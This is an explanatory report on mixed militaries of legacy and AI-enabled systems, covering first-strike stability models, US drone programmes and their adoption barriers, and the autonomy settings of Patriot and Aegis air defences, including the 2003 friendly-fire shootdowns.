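# Military forces that mix old and AI-enabled systems, and why first-strike advantage is hard to assess

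## What a mixed force is and how first-strike advantage is calculated

A mixed force is a military that combines older and AI-enabled systems, and crewed and uncrewed platforms, under different degrees of human supervision. Every large military is now a mixed force because armed forces add new software and machines to the equipment they already own. The mixture matters most in a crisis, when each government has to judge how it would fare if it attacked first and how it would fare if the other side did. The difference between those two outcomes is the first-strike advantage. Strategists have had a method for reasoning about it since the late 1950s, when the weapons were nuclear bombers and missiles.

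The 45th Armoured Brigade, which Germany is building up in Lithuania, is a small-scale mixed force. Its tank, the Leopard 2A6, is a legacy system, meaning equipment designed before current AI methods and still in service. *Tanks test the waters* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the brigade practising a contested river crossing in November 2026, with wire mesh over some of the turrets to protect against drones. The brigade also flies drones. It took 350 of them to an exercise in June, alongside some 2,900 soldiers and 800 vehicles from eight NATO states, according to the news agency report *German army to expand drone deployment* (2026). In one scenario at the exercise, a drone steered through a trailing fibre-optic cable destroyed a German Puma infantry fighting vehicle, the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2026) reported.

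The newest element is the loitering munition, a small aircraft that can wait over an area and then dive onto a target. In November the troops flew two types with inert warheads, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, into tank targets. The HX-2 carries software meant to recognise a target, follow it and find it again when the radio link degrades, while people still decide whether to attack, according to InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026). Both weapons are still on trial. In February a parliamentary committee approved an order for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtuses, with first deliveries due in early 2027 and the Lithuania brigade the first to receive them, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. The Leopard tanks will remain in service alongside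 them.

### Degrees of human supervision

Three phrases describe how closely people control a system that can use force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene in time.

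More than one of these labels can apply to the same machine, because supervision depends on the task and the autonomy setting. The autonomy setting is the operating mode that determines how much a system may do without approval, and it can often be changed in software. The HX-2, for example, can follow a tank without a person's permission but needs permission to hit it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Saab Gripen E, including in air combat, against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. A person sat in the first aircraft to supervise, so an observer on the ground would have seen two crewed jets of the same family.

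The degree of human supervision can also change in mid-flight. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that take over a drone's final approach when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. After that, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if the pilot chose the target. Wood and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human input at the time, and they point out that drones of this sort often fall short of the definition but hold the capability in reserve. A rival can count such drones in satellite photographs but cannot tell from the photographs how much autonomy they are set to use.

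### AI in weapons and AI in decision support

Much of the AI in a modern military is in decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or proposes targets and plans while people formally decide. Militaries have used these systems since the 1970s, first with hand-built decision trees and now with models that learn from data. Wood and colleagues give two Israeli examples. Gospel combines drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings and infrastructure as targets. Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to pose a threat; outsiders know of it mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every strike.

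With an autonomous weapon, the worry is mostly whether it reliably recognises what its makers trained it to recognise. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock onto a fixed target by itself in an emergency, after training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of film, but outsiders have no better way to check. With decision support, the worry is that people may accept a recommendation because a machine made it (automation bias) or because of how the screen presents it. A human would then formally remain in the loop but contribute little.

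Both uses affect the case for striking first, but in different ways. A munition that can find a tank without a radio link changes what an attack would achieve. A targeting system does too, by shortening the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, deciding to strike, striking, and checking the result. But decision-support software can also change what a leader believes about the enemy, including whether the enemy is about to attack, and that belief matters most in the theory of first strikes.

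### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its standard form at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In the book version, Schelling (1980) describes an armed householder who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to.

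Schelling then modeled the fear numerically. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20% on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80% on both sides, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The limit is 50%. Below it, fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the original risk, and once either side's chance of a mistaken attack passes it, both sides attack, so the model does not produce a spiral.

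This result assumes that both sides know the numbers and that leaders can only attack or not attack. Schelling found that a spiral does appear once warning systems are included. A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull, so that nobody reacts, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and provoke a war. For a given budget, standards that reduce one error increase the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will tolerate more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which tends to respond in the same way. Both can end up more likely to start a war by accident than either would choose if they could make a binding agreement. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve the other's alert system. He also noted that some improvements in warning technology could leave both sides with more false alarms, so better sensors may not calm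 a crisis.

### The strike threshold

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, reduced the leader's choice to one number in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). This number, the "critical risk", is the probability of enemy attack at which a leader is indifferent between striking and waiting.

Set the worth of peace at 1. Let F be the worth of striking first and S the worth of being struck first, with S below F and F below 1. A leader who strikes gets F. A leader who waits gets peace if the enemy holds back and S if the enemy attacks. If p is the chance that the leader gives to an enemy attack, waiting is worth (1 − p) + pS, and striking is better when

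F > (1 − p) + pS, that is, when p > (1 − F) / (1 − S).

The fraction on the right is the strike threshold. If S = 0.2 and F, the value of striking first, is 0.4, a leader needs to be more than 75% sure of an enemy attack before striking makes sense. The threshold falls to 50% at F = 0.6 and to 25% at F = 0.8. An ordinary crisis might raise a leader's suspicion to 25%.

| Worth of striking first (F) | Worth of being struck first (S) | First-strike advantage (F − S) | Strike threshold |
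|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |

An advantage of 0.4 gives a threshold of 50% when F is 0.6 but only 20% when F is 0.9. The thresholds differ because the leader also has to weigh 1 − F, the loss from starting a war that might never have come.

Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold. With F held at 0.6, raising S from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 50% to 80%, and if S equals F, the leader would gain nothing by striking even when certain of attack. The threshold falls when peace is worth less. Ellsberg listed setbacks that make the absence of all-out war less attractive, such as losses in a limited war and uprisings at home. If the value of peace drops from 1 to 0.8 while F stays at 0.6 and S at 0.2, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%.

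Ellsberg's formula gives an attacker the payoff F whether or not the enemy was also about to attack, whereas in Schelling's model two simultaneous attacks partly disrupt each other. With Schelling's payoffs, the threshold is 33% under Ellsberg's formula and 50% under Schelling's model. Where surprise is hard to achieve, Ellsberg's formula makes striking look better than it is.

The model is especially useful for tracing how a single weapons purchase affects both sides. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put American intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected launchers that were slow to fire. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the missiles, so they would do little to deter one and would hardly lower the Soviet payoff from striking first (F). They would do great damage if America fired first, which would lower the Soviet payoff from being struck first (S)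 and raise the American F. Both sides' thresholds for striking first would fall, and Soviet leaders, seeing that America had more to gain from striking first, would have more reason to expect an attack. The same calculation applies to any new weapon, crewed or uncrewed, that can do great damage but is easy to destroy on the ground.

### Conventional and nuclear first strikes

Ellsberg and Schelling were writing about all-out nuclear attack. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) defined a first strike as a large-scale nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland, meant to disarm or destroy the opponent, limit damage to one's own country, or shift the nuclear balance. A strike meant to disarm is a counterforce strike, which targets the opponent's weapons before they can be used. A conventional first strike has the more limited aim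 of starting a war with an advantage, by wrecking aircraft on their runways, sinking ships in port or blinding air defences.

The same formula covers both, with very different values in it. In the nuclear case F is tiny unless the strike destroys nearly everything, because a few surviving warheads can ruin the attacker. If F is 0.05 and S is 0, the threshold is 95%. Davis reached much the same judgement about the superpowers of 1989: going first would make sense only for a leader who was absolutely certain that the other side was about to attack. In the conventional case a leader may hope to win quickly at a bearable price, which puts F much closer to 1 and the threshold much lower. (If F exceeds 1, the leader prefers war to peace and needs no fear to start one. That is plain aggression, and the rule does not apply.)

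F also depends on how a good outcome is defined. Davis drew a hypothetical chart, of the kind military staffs show to leaders, in which going first destroyed far more of one class of enemy targets than going second. A companion chart showed that deaths at home would far exceed what a prudent leader would accept under either option, and the apparent advantage vanished. For the same forces, a staff that measures success by targets destroyed will therefore report a lower threshold than one that measures it by national survival.

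Kent, DeValk and Thaler, RAND colleagues of Davis, turned the comparison into a test for whole arsenals in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988). They compared how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. The situation was stable if neither superpower perceived the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis, and American and Soviet forces met that standard. Cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could harm it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide missile defences generally reduced stability. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the enemy had left after a first strike, which would raise F for the defence's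 owner.

The wider term, crisis stability, also covers conventional war. It means that neither side feels pressed to attack out of fear that the other is about to. Conventional and nuclear stability are hard to separate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that if AI speeds up conventional fighting, a nuclear-armed state may fear losing before it can make a reasoned decision, and may turn to riskier postures such as launching on warning. How much it has to fear depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, which in turn depends on whether its launchers would survive.

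### How uncertainty changes the decision

Nobody knows the value of F. A government can count aircraft and missiles, but a force ratio leaves out how well untried software will work on the first night of a war. In the formula, greater uncertainty about F does not make a risk-neutral leader, who cares only about the average result, more cautious if the average F stays the same. An even chance of F = 0.4 or F = 0.8 gives the same 50% threshold as a certain F of 0.6.

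An error in the average value of F or S can lead a leader to strike when waiting would be better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. Suppose a leader sees a 40% chance of enemy attack and, after a successful demonstration, puts F at 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4. With S at 0.2, waiting is worth 0.68. The leader strikes because 0.8 is higher, but the strike is really worth only 0.4. Distrust can be just as dangerous when the software runs the defences. If S is really 0.5 but a leader who doubts the new interceptors puts it at 0.2, then with F at 0.6, the chance of enemy attack above which striking first looks better drops from 80% to 50%.

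A country that estimates its own forces accurately may still be attacked if its rival estimates them differently. Ellsberg warned that American estimates of Soviet payoffs might be "critically mistaken". For example, a country's generals may know that their new drones perform badly, so they put F at 0.4 and would need to be 75% sure of an attack before striking. Their neighbour, having seen the drones on parade, puts the same F at 0.8 and concludes that the generals would need to be only 25% sure. The neighbour now has reason to expect an attack that nobody is planning. If that expectation passes its own threshold, it strikes, and the generals will have had little warning because they did not think they were threatening anyone. Schelling's result that fear of the other's fear adds nothing fails here because the two sides are using different numbers.

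Davis expected people in a nuclear crisis to judge erratically rather than go by the average, giving heavy weight to the worst case when they wanted to reject an option and to the best case when they were desperate. Leaders with the same intelligence reports can therefore have different thresholds for striking, depending on which option they judge by its worst or best case. Suppose F averages 0.6 and S averages 0.2. A leader who focuses on how badly an attack might go, and plans on F = 0.4, has a threshold of 75% and is harder to provoke. A leader who focuses on the worst that waiting could bring, and plans on S = 0, has a threshold of 40%. If that leader also assumes the best case for attacking, F = 0.8, the threshold falls to 20%.

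## American drone programmes and why new systems join old ones instead of replacing them

To estimate what drones would add to an American surprise attack, a foreign general staff needs to know how many drones American units have and whether those units can use them. Pentagon announcements are a poor guide to either. In 2023 the Biden administration started the Replicator Initiative to field cheap, expendable autonomous systems to counter China, and promised "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline, in August 2025, the programme had delivered only hundreds.

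*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies eight barriers to such programmes. The technology may not work well enough (technical problems). Officers may prefer the equipment they know (cultural inertia), buying rules may delay a purchase (bureaucratic processes), and Congress or voters may oppose it (political obstacles). Factories may be unable to build enough (industrial challenges). A finished system must then pass its trials (testing and evaluation), units must learn to operate, supply and repair it (integration), and commanders must approve what it does on each mission (oversight). While any of these barriers delays a new system, the armed forces keep using the old one.

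### Replicator's missing budget

Replicator had no budget line of its own, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, presented as a way to deliver drones faster without "new bureaucracy". Because the money came through the armed services, the Replicator team had to use the services' existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that such bureaucratic hurdles were a major reason for its poor results.

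American industry also limited the programmes. US rules restrict Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer called building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". That sounds like an exaggeration, but wages alone differ tenfold. The average worker at a drone and electronics firm in Kyiv earns $500 a month, while a comparable American earns over $5,000.

Units that received the new drones got no new doctrine for using them. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to an opinion article in Defense One (2026). A Chinese planner who had taken the 2023 promise literally would have expected several times as many drones as existed. The planner would have overestimated the American payoff from striking first (F) and thought Washington more ready to attack than it was.

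### The Shadow drone and the Apache helicopter

The Army's attempt to pair drones with attack helicopters began well. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN flew drones with Apache helicopters. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, said missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked as a team. His figures did not come from a trial, but at least one Apache pilot also thought he was seeing the future of warfare.

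In 2014 the Army began pairing drones with Apaches in its regular units, mainly because it was retiring the OH-58, a Vietnam-era scout helicopter, and needed something else to find targets for the Apaches. It chose the RQ-7 Shadow, a familiar drone designed so that an Apache pilot could take control of it. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Apache crews were already busy with their own sensors and had little attention to spare for a drone that worked badly with their cockpit. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still kept the arrangement until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

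Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who served in one of the squadrons, blames the Army's culture for the failure. He says the Army treated the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots, rewarded persistence, and gave junior leaders no good way to report that the pairing did not work. In 2021 it named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, had argued against a larger drone fleet: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." But the drone was also slow to launch and limited by weather, which culture does not explain. The Army picked the wrong aircraft, and its culture better explains why it took a decade to give up.

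Infantry brigades, which used the Shadow only for surveillance, valued it, while a former operator said that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". An outsider would not have learned this from counting Shadows or reading official publications. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing of Shadows with Apache helicopters. A foreign analyst who believed them would have assumed that Apache squadrons could use Shadows, when some had left theirs at home.

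### Old aircraft that stay and new ones that arrive late

Drones become legacy systems too. For more than a decade the Air Force has wanted to retire the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone that copes better with jamming. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees have repeatedly blocked the retirement because they are not satisfied with the Air Force's plans for a replacement. In another case, politicians of both parties lobbied for years to continue the Littoral Combat Ship, despite decades of technical trouble and cost overruns, because thousands of manufacturing jobs depended on it.

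The Navy's experience with the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting, suggests that the committees have some reason to be cautious about replacements. The Navy received an urgent request for the helicopter in 2011 and gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Pentagon cleared it for operations only in 2019, after six more years of development and trials. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. If the Navy had retired older aircraft because of the 2012 contract, it would have waited seven years for a replacement that lasted five years.

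Steckler uses the Fire Scout to show how long testing takes, but its accidents so soon after clearance give little reason to think the tests were too strict. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Weapons may reach units sooner, but American commanders will know less about how well the weapons work. The best object-detection models that can run on a drone's small onboard computer already perform roughly 30% worse in the field than their laboratory versions.

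Commanders may also decline to use what they have. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat, according to a defence official interviewed for Steckler's study. This was probably sensible for a ship under attack, but it also means that two ships of the same class can run different software while looking the same from the outside. Human approval also adds delay. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so the speed of a kill chain can depend more on the rules in force than on the aircraft.

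### Why money is not enough

The adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, fits this record. It holds that how fast a military adopts a technology depends on how much money it has and how much it must change its organisation to use the technology at scale. A rich military can therefore be slow if a new weapon would upset established units, careers and routines. The Army already owned Shadows, for instance, but the Apache squadrons would have had to change how they fought to get much from them.

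The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of judging a country's prospects by what it invents. He argues that a state gains a transformative military advantage only if it can spread a technology widely. An analyst who accepts this would pay more attention to how many American units have trained with the finished equipment than to prototypes.

Horowitz's theory also suggests that American drone programmes may not keep failing. A weapon that is cheap and needs little reorganisation should spread fast, and the United States now has one.

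### The case for faster change

In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a firm with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later American forces were using it in the war with Iran. The basic design was already proven, and a drone that flies into its target never has to land on a ship, as the Fire Scout did. It is still unclear how many SpektreWorks can build. But the use of LUCAS within months of Replicator's deadline shows that it would have been a mistake to write off American drones when that deadline passed.

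The Pentagon's leaders also say they are removing the causes of the earlier failures. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". The War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, is carrying it out through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which include AI-powered swarms, software agents for battle management and a platform that gives staff access to generative AI. The department has replaced the scattered offices that divided responsibility for the Switchblade with executives who each control a whole portfolio of weapons. It has also abolished its notoriously slow process for approving requirements. Software has spread faster than drones, especially in targeting.

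The budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise DAWG's funding from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total for drones and defences against them at $75 billion. A Pentagon official, who put the DAWG request at $53.6 billion, told Task & Purpose that it covers all the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance. The request is very large, but part of the 240-fold rise is an accounting change, because it compares one small office's budget with something close to the whole drone budget.

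On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth wants it to both buy and operate drones, so that operators and engineers can make changes quickly. The services are also creating career fields for specialists in autonomous systems. A command with its own money, staff and career paths would have most of what Replicator lacked, which is a good reason not to use Replicator's record to predict how the command will perform.

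### The budget and the command in December 2026

Congress has not approved most of the money. More than $53 billion of the autonomy request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation in mid-October, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds were to come from the same bill, whose passage is doubtful.

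The prospects have since worsened. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" but left room for a smaller one, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senators prefer annual funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost $92 billion extra for a list of priorities, so drones would share the money with munitions, missile defence, shipbuilding and readiness. The committee wrote that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not bring progress on any of them.

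A tighter budget could lead the Pentagon to replace more old systems. With an extra $54 billion, the services could buy drones and keep nearly everything else. Without that money, the Pentagon would have to decide how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Congress would have a say in that choice, and its treatment of the Global Hawk suggests that it would keep many old weapons.

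The Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A new unified command needs a law, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would allow one, with its own testing powers and limited buying powers, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine described the provision as "permissive, not mandatory", Novelly reported. If Congress passes no law, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

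Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The new headquarters would therefore join the existing military structure, much as the drones join the existing aircraft.

A published target date can influence a rival. If Chinese leaders believed that American drones would be far stronger after October 2027, they would value continued peace less and be more willing to strike before then. Replicator and the Fire Scout both give them reason not to take the date literally.

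### Whether to reorganise around AI yet

Hegseth's critics doubt that the armed forces should build a command around robotics and AI. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, called the Senate's version "likely to be counterproductive" in a Common Dreams article. Most American commands cover a region or a function, but this one would cover a class of tools, many of which Carr expects to become part of a soldier's personal equipment. He thinks each service should distribute them to its lowest levels.

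Another reason to wait is that a command designed around today's piloted drones might be poorly suited to later autonomous ones. Most drones at the front in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot, and the head of the Ukrainian drone-autonomy firm The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Steckler thinks the Army's plan to obtain millions of drones in two or three years may produce many cheap machines under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. Autonomy needs sensors and computers that large aircraft can carry but most small, expendable drones cannot.

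Waiting also has drawbacks. The Army spent ten years fitting the Shadow into helicopter squadrons that did not want it, and Replicator suffered because it depended on other people's budgets. Task Force ODIN did better because it treated drones as combat power in their own right, assigned aircraft according to the mission, and kept changing its hardware and software. These cases support giving drone units their own money and the freedom to experiment. They are weaker evidence for a four-star headquarters, since ODIN was only a task force.

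### What a major war would change

Steckler also considers what would happen to the eight barriers if a total war with a peer such as China began tomorrow.

| Barrier | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|
| Political | Among the first to fall; budgets pass quickly |
| Bureaucratic | Falls soon afterwards, as leaders accept more risk |
| Cultural | Persists in the early stages, then gives way |
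| Testing | Trials speed up, but weapons still need a minimum of safety and reliability |
| Technical | Money and talent pour in; the hardest problems may remain |
| Industrial | Output rises; high labour costs and missing components remain |
| Integration | Remains difficult at scale, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Approvals speed up, but people still authorise the use of force |

History partly supports the optimistic entries. The American government created the War Production Board, with broad power over industry, within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Ukrainian commanders who had resisted small piloted drones changed their minds once the alternative was losing more territory. But even with two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems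 than to enemy fire.

Militaries integrate new weapons slowly, even when the weapon is familiar and the need is urgent. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine receive F-16 fighters, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently and had crashes linked to pilot error. An autonomous system without an established doctrine would probably take longer to integrate. Steckler therefore expects a military that needs weapons quickly to choose cheap, simple drones with human pilots over advanced autonomous ones, so a major war might at first make the American force larger without making it much more autonomous.

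Commanders would find it easier to loosen oversight than integration, since they can relax their own rules. Steckler thinks they should be careful about doing so. Full autonomy may save lives when a missile is heading for a city, but letting machines make decisions that call for moral judgement could speed up escalation and make leaders quicker to use force.

The industrial barrier has the most direct effect on first-strike advantage. American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to control the world market for the older types of chip that drones use in large numbers. In a war between the two countries, the United States would struggle to replace drones lost in the first days. A surprise attack on American drone stocks would therefore do lasting damage, which raises China's payoff from striking first (F) and lowers the payoff the United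 States can expect if it waits and is struck (S). The rise in F lowers China's strike threshold, and the fall in S lowers the American one.

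## Patriot and Aegis, air defences whose degree of human control can be switched

The success of a surprise attack depends partly on the defender's air defences, whose crews may have only seconds to respond. The United States therefore automated air defence long before it bought AI-enabled drones. Its Army has used Patriot, a ground-based missile system, since the early 1980s. The Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Both are legacy systems with autonomy settings that the crew can change during a battle.

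### From detection to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, where two people run the engagement. The radar detects and follows an object, producing a track. The computer compares the track's flight profile with those of known threats and sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF). MIT Technology Review explains that the computer's conclusion then appears on the screen as an icon, so an operator first sees a label such as "ballistic missile" and has to look further for the evidence behind it. After launch, the interceptor follows the target and corrects its own course.

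An Aegis ship goes through the same steps with a larger crew. Its captain can also approve rules for particular kinds of track, so that the ship fires automatically at a fast, low object heading straight for it but lets the crew decide whether to fire at aircraft. Sources name the Aegis modes differently, but the modes cover the range in the table.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the operator does | Human supervision |
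|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies tracks and recommends engagements | Approves each launch | In the loop |
| Patriot, automatic | Also launches at tracks that meet its criteria | Watches and can stop it | On the loop |
| Aegis, manual | Follows and displays tracks | Chooses the target and orders each step | In the loop |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Prepares the engagement | Gives the order to fire | In the loop |
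| Aegis, automatic | Fires at tracks that match the captain's rules | Watches and can stop it | On the loop |

A crew under attack from dozens of missiles may have no time to approve each launch. Human approval matters much more when the crew sees one ambiguous radar track among many friendly aircraft. Patriot crews in Kuwait and Iraq mostly faced this second situation in 2003, but their equipment and training were meant for attacks by many missiles at once.

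### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but its rules also let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. As the Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired.

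The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors found by a British board of inquiry. One was the classification software. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

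The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked its encrypted signal, Mode 4, before the flight and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a factor, though loading them might not have helped if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power.

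The battery may have lacked the codes because its communications were so limited. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had no wider picture of the airspace to check their screen against. In addition, the officers who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

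Apart from the classification criteria, these faults lay mostly in how the systems worked together, so a test of either the Tornado or the Patriot alone would have missed most of them. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights, and the Patriot missile hit what the crew aimed at. But the Tornado's transponder was silent, its route had been planned without regard to the Patriot batteries, and the battery it flew towards had neither the codes nor the air picture that might have identified it.

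The American investigation placed more of the blame on the aircraft. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

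The inquiries also differ on how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley's study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), gives less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different points. Either way, the crew would have done better to wait, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change and the computer would then probably have reclassified it, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

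### The American F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to launch status, and that battery fired two interceptors. On a battery set to automatic, such an order is the last human decision, because the computer can launch as soon as the launchers are ready.

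Two batteries with the same type of radar and the same classification rules can make the same mistake, though the second battery's report must have looked like confirmation. Such a mistake would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many systems at once because they share a component or a model. This is only a possible explanation, as CENTCOM did not say in its published summary why the batteries got it wrong. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, described similar errors in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Operators saw ballistic missiles on their screens where there was nothing, or where there was an American aircraft.

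### Automation for a different kind of attack

Patriot did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defense secretary, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, certainly intercepting eight and probably the ninth.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of the 11 American engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, a rate Hawley and the Army considered unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The two rates differ so much because there were very few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

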